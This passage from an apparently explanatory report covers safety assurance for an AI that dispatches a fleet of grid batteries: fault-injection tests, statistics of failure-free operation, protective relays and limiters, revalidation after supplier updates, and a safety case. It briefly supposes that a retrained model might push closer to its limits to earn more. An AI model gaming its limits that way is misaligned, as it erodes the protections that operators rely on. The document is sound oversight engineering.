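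*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a gradual roll-out, in which safe operation at one scale supports the case for a larger one. A fair objection is that the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. For the batteries, the limits have to address this objection. The AI is allowed to start with 20 batteries because the grid can survive a 200 MW swing, not because a few months without one have shown that it won't happen.

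### Deliberate faults

Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so testers have to cause the faults themselves. The hardware stage should include at least these:

| Deliberate fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The AI orders the whole fleet to reverse | Output changes by at most 100 MW a minute and stays within 300 MW of the day's plan |
| The AI repeats a small permitted step every ten seconds | The same limits hold |
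| The 40 batteries on the shared line discharge while 40 elsewhere charge | The command check rejects the command before the line overloads |
| The AI's decision program freezes | The fallback controller takes over after two missed signals |
| All 200 sites lose communications, then regain them together | The batteries follow their stored plan after ten minutes, with no jump in output either time |
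| One line meter reads 5% low, or repeats an hour-old value | The system uses the more cautious reading, and an alarm sounds |

Testers should also switch off the outer protections one after another, because a working command check rejects the shared-line overload before the limiter or the relay has to act. With the check off, the limiter should hold the line within its rating. If the limiter is also off, the relay should trip the line.

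Another test is to replace the AI with a program that searches for the most harmful commands. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, points out that if every possible output is safe, a random number generator would be safe too. Engineers can test the system with one, but random commands are a much weaker test. If each battery picks an output at random between −5 and +5 MW, the choices mostly cancel, and the fleet's total will rarely exceed about 120 MW in either direction.

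These tests find faults, but they don't measure how often the AI will fail in service. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) explains the difference with an old study of IBM software, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. To estimate a failure rate, engineers need to test conditions in roughly the proportions found in real use, or correct for the difference when they calculate the rate.

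### What failure-free operation can prove

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). If λ were 3/T, that chance would be e⁻³, or about 5%. After T hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that:

λ < 3/T

A year (8,760 hours) without a dangerous mistake shows only that the rate of such mistakes is below about 3.4×10⁻⁴ per hour, or three a year. To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the lowest that engineers may assume for an ordinary control system, the AI would have to run for 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without one. If it made one dangerous mistake during the test, the requirement would rise to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

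Driverless cars have the same problem. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate of about one death per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Evidence gathered before a test can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives an example in which counting such evidence reduced the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. But engineers have to justify the confidence they had before the test. They can do this for a relay by reviewing its design, but not for a trained model, because it has no readable design.

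### Why 100 sites don't make it four months

If 100 sites ran the same model, they would accumulate a combined 300,000 hours in about four months (3,000 hours per site). The formula would give the same answer as for one site over 34 years, but the evidence would be much weaker.

All the sites would have the same season, and probably the same prices and weather fronts. A test from April to July would include no cold snap at any site. A model that makes a dangerous mistake in severe cold may make it at all 100 sites on the same evening, after four months without a failure at any of them.

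More sites add some information, because their meters, lines and local demand differ. A rough rule from survey statistics is that n correlated results give about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 sites count as about nine, and the test would take nearly four years. Nobody knows the true correlation for a new model, and rare failures may be more strongly correlated than everyday errors.

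Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, work out the extreme case where every test in a series has the same result. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then have about a 99.99% chance of passing the whole series, however long it was. They also find that a very long run of successes can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. Such a run may be a sign that the tests are too easy or that nobody is noticing the failures.

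Adelard notes that test results apply only to the version tested, and few suppliers will leave a model unchanged for four years, let alone 34.

### Testing the protection instead

The relay on the shared line is much easier to test, because engineers can simulate overloads instead of waiting for real ones. The same formula applies, with tests in place of hours. To show with 95% confidence that the relay fails on no more than one demand in 100, they need about 300 tests without a failure, which takes five hours at one test a minute.

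Testing for stricter targets is still feasible. Salako and Zhao cite a protection system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, with a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing with 99% confidence that the system meets this target takes about 46,000 tests, or a month at one test a minute.

The relay is also simpler to test because it measures one current and compares it with one setting. If it works just above and just below that setting, it will almost certainly work at other currents. Adelard warns that this reasoning doesn't apply to AI, which can fail on ordinary inputs far from any obvious boundary.

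So the utility should put most of its effort into proving the protection. That strategy fails in several situations:

- The protection doesn't measure the harm. No number of relay tests will show that the batteries will have enough energy for the evening peak.
- The protection isn't small. A command check that simulates the whole grid may need almost as much testing as the AI.
- The AI causes demands that the tests left out, such as a slow overload just below the trip setting or an overload during a maintenance bypass.
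- The setting is wrong. A relay can pass all 300 tests against a line rating that is too high.

### Periodic tests

Three hundred tests in one afternoon show that the relay's design works, but they don't show that its parts will still work next year. Engineers have to keep testing the relay for hidden faults, and how well they test matters as much as how often.

If yearly tests find every hidden fault, the relay fails on about 0.9% of demands. But a test that injects a current and checks the trip signal without opening the circuit breaker might miss a tenth of the faults. Those faults would remain until someone replaced the equipment, perhaps after 15 years. The average probability of failure would then rise to about 2.1%, above the utility's limit of 1.1%. An occasional full test, with the line out of service, would find the faults that the yearly tests miss.

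Testers check a limiter by sending a command beyond its limit and measuring the response on a separate meter. An interlock needs two tests. For the earthing switch, the crew first makes the line safe, then feeds the interlock a false signal that the line is live and confirms that the switch won't close. They then remove the signal and confirm that the switch closes, because an interlock that blocks everything would pass the first test.

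Lundteigen recommends using the faults found in service to adjust the test interval. If the limiter in each of the 200 batteries develops hidden faults at the same rate as the relay, yearly tests should find three or four faults across the fleet. Nine would be unlikely by chance, so the utility should look for a shared cause and test more often.

### What to repeat after a change

Adelard expects almost any change to the data, the model or the training process to require complete revalidation. Even a different order of training data can significantly change the result. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that not every change needs complete revalidation, and that companies should assess the effect of each one.

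The two positions are compatible if engineers treat the AI and its protection separately. A retrained model needs all its tests again, but the relay's test results remain valid because the relay hasn't changed.

| Change | What to repeat | What can stand |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained dispatch model | All five stages, and the estimate of how often the relay will have to act | Tests of the relay and limiters |
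| A new prompt or tool for the language-model agent that drafts the daily plan | Its test tasks, several times each. For a new tool, also the hazard analysis and permissions | Tests of the dispatch model, if a person still approves the plan |
| A new power line or large solar farm | Line ratings, relay settings, the command check's grid model and the simulations | Tests of hardware timing |
| New limiter firmware | The deliberate faults, first on a few batteries | Tests of the dispatch model |

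Changes to the grid are the easiest to overlook because the AI itself stays the same. A solar farm built by another company could create conditions that the model's training data didn't cover, without any entry in the utility's change log.

### An update from the supplier

Suppose the supplier of the dispatch AI releases a new version one Tuesday night and describes it as a "minor accuracy improvement". The utility could handle it as follows:

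1. The update goes to a separate test computer. The supplier has no means of installing it on the live system.
2. Engineers confirm that the file came from the supplier and get a list of changes. The list shows that the supplier retrained the model, so this isn't minor.
3. They run a year of logged inputs, about 105,000 updates, through the old and new versions. The command check would have rejected 1% of the old version's commands but rejects 3% of the new one's.
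4. They stop and ask why. The new version may earn more by operating closer to the limits, which would make the protection act more often. If the supplier can't explain the increase, the utility keeps the old version.
5. If the explanation is satisfactory, the new version repeats the simulations and deliberate faults, then runs beside the old one without control.
6. It takes over 20 batteries, then the rest in steps. The old version stays ready to return.

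If every update had to run alongside the operators for a full winter, the utility could hardly ever install one. A shorter trial and replays of past winters seem a reasonable compromise for a retrained model of the same type. But the utility shouldn't count the old version's years of safe operation in the new version's favor unless it has good evidence that the new version is at least as safe.

When an urgent security fix creates pressure to skip the tests, it is better to run the fleet on the fallback controller until the tests are finished.

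If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the utility may not know when it has changed. To check, the utility can send the model the same 100 stored inputs every morning. If the model is a narrow trained controller and its answers have changed, the utility should switch to the fallback controller and call the supplier. The test is less useful for a language-model agent, whose answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. ONR wants contracts to provide for secure and traceable updates, and notes that the operating company remains legally accountable whatever the contract says.

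### A safety case for the battery AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with a test result, a calculation or a record. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest part without repeating all the work.

Nuclear regulators have started to practise this with AI. In the ONR trial, regulators and companies wrote mock cases for using AI to find defects in X-ray images of welds and to sort and measure radioactive waste. The cases rested on three claims: that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it continues to meet them. ONR found no fundamental reason the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, but this is not a formal regulatory position.

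The weld system's target was to find 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. Testing it on 29 defective welds would be enough to show this, if it missed none. That is far easier than showing a rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, although serious defects are so rare that good examples are hard to collect. The waste-sorting AI recognised about 80% of items, and a conventional gamma detector checked the radioactivity of the items the AI picked out. As ONR describes it, that check would not catch an item the AI had missed.

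An international trial run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency considered AI that looks for anomalies in live data from power stations. According to the agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants concluded that an AI's ability to explain its output is not enough where safety depends heavily on the AI, and that several layers of protection remain essential. Both trials concerned AI that analyses data, so they offer little evidence on whether a regulator would accept AI that sends commands every five minutes.

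For the batteries, the main claim could be that AI control will not cause a blackout, and will not cause harm from an overload of the shared line more than once in 1,000 years.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have found every serious way the AI's commands could cause harm (weakest claim) | Hazard analysis, searches for harmful commands, records of near misses | Nobody can show that the list is complete |
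| No permitted change in the fleet's output can destabilise the grid | Calculations, ramp tests and the grid operator's reserves | Other companies' batteries may react at the same moment |
| The limiter and relay prevent harm on the shared line, even if the AI makes ten dangerous mistakes a year | Deliberate faults, 300 relay tests and yearly tests | A wrong line rating could defeat both |
| Operators can take back control in time | Timed handovers and shifts without the AI | Practice days are easier than real emergencies |
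| All of this stays true after changes | Update records and the daily test inputs | The grid may change without anyone reviewing the case |

The case in the table assumes that the AI makes ten dangerous mistakes a year and requires the limiter to stop 99 of every 100. Engineers can test whether the limiter does this, but demonstrating that the AI rarely makes mistakes would take decades. Adelard similarly expects a case for AI to rest mainly on the wider system, because it is so hard to establish confidence in the AI itself. Its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) leaves the frequency of AI failures out of its risk ratings because it may be too hard to estimate.

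Adelard would also accept an argument that an AI's remaining risks are worthwhile because it prevents larger ones. That argument might apply to an AI that helped the grid survive the loss of a power station, but it would not apply to one that the utility installed to earn trading income.

To test the remaining claim, about the list of hazards, a second team could repeat the analysis without seeing the first team's results. Any serious hazard that only one team found would suggest that there are more to find. The utility should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the case. A near miss caused by a hazard on neither team's list would be a good reason to return the AI to 20 batteries until engineers understood what had happened.
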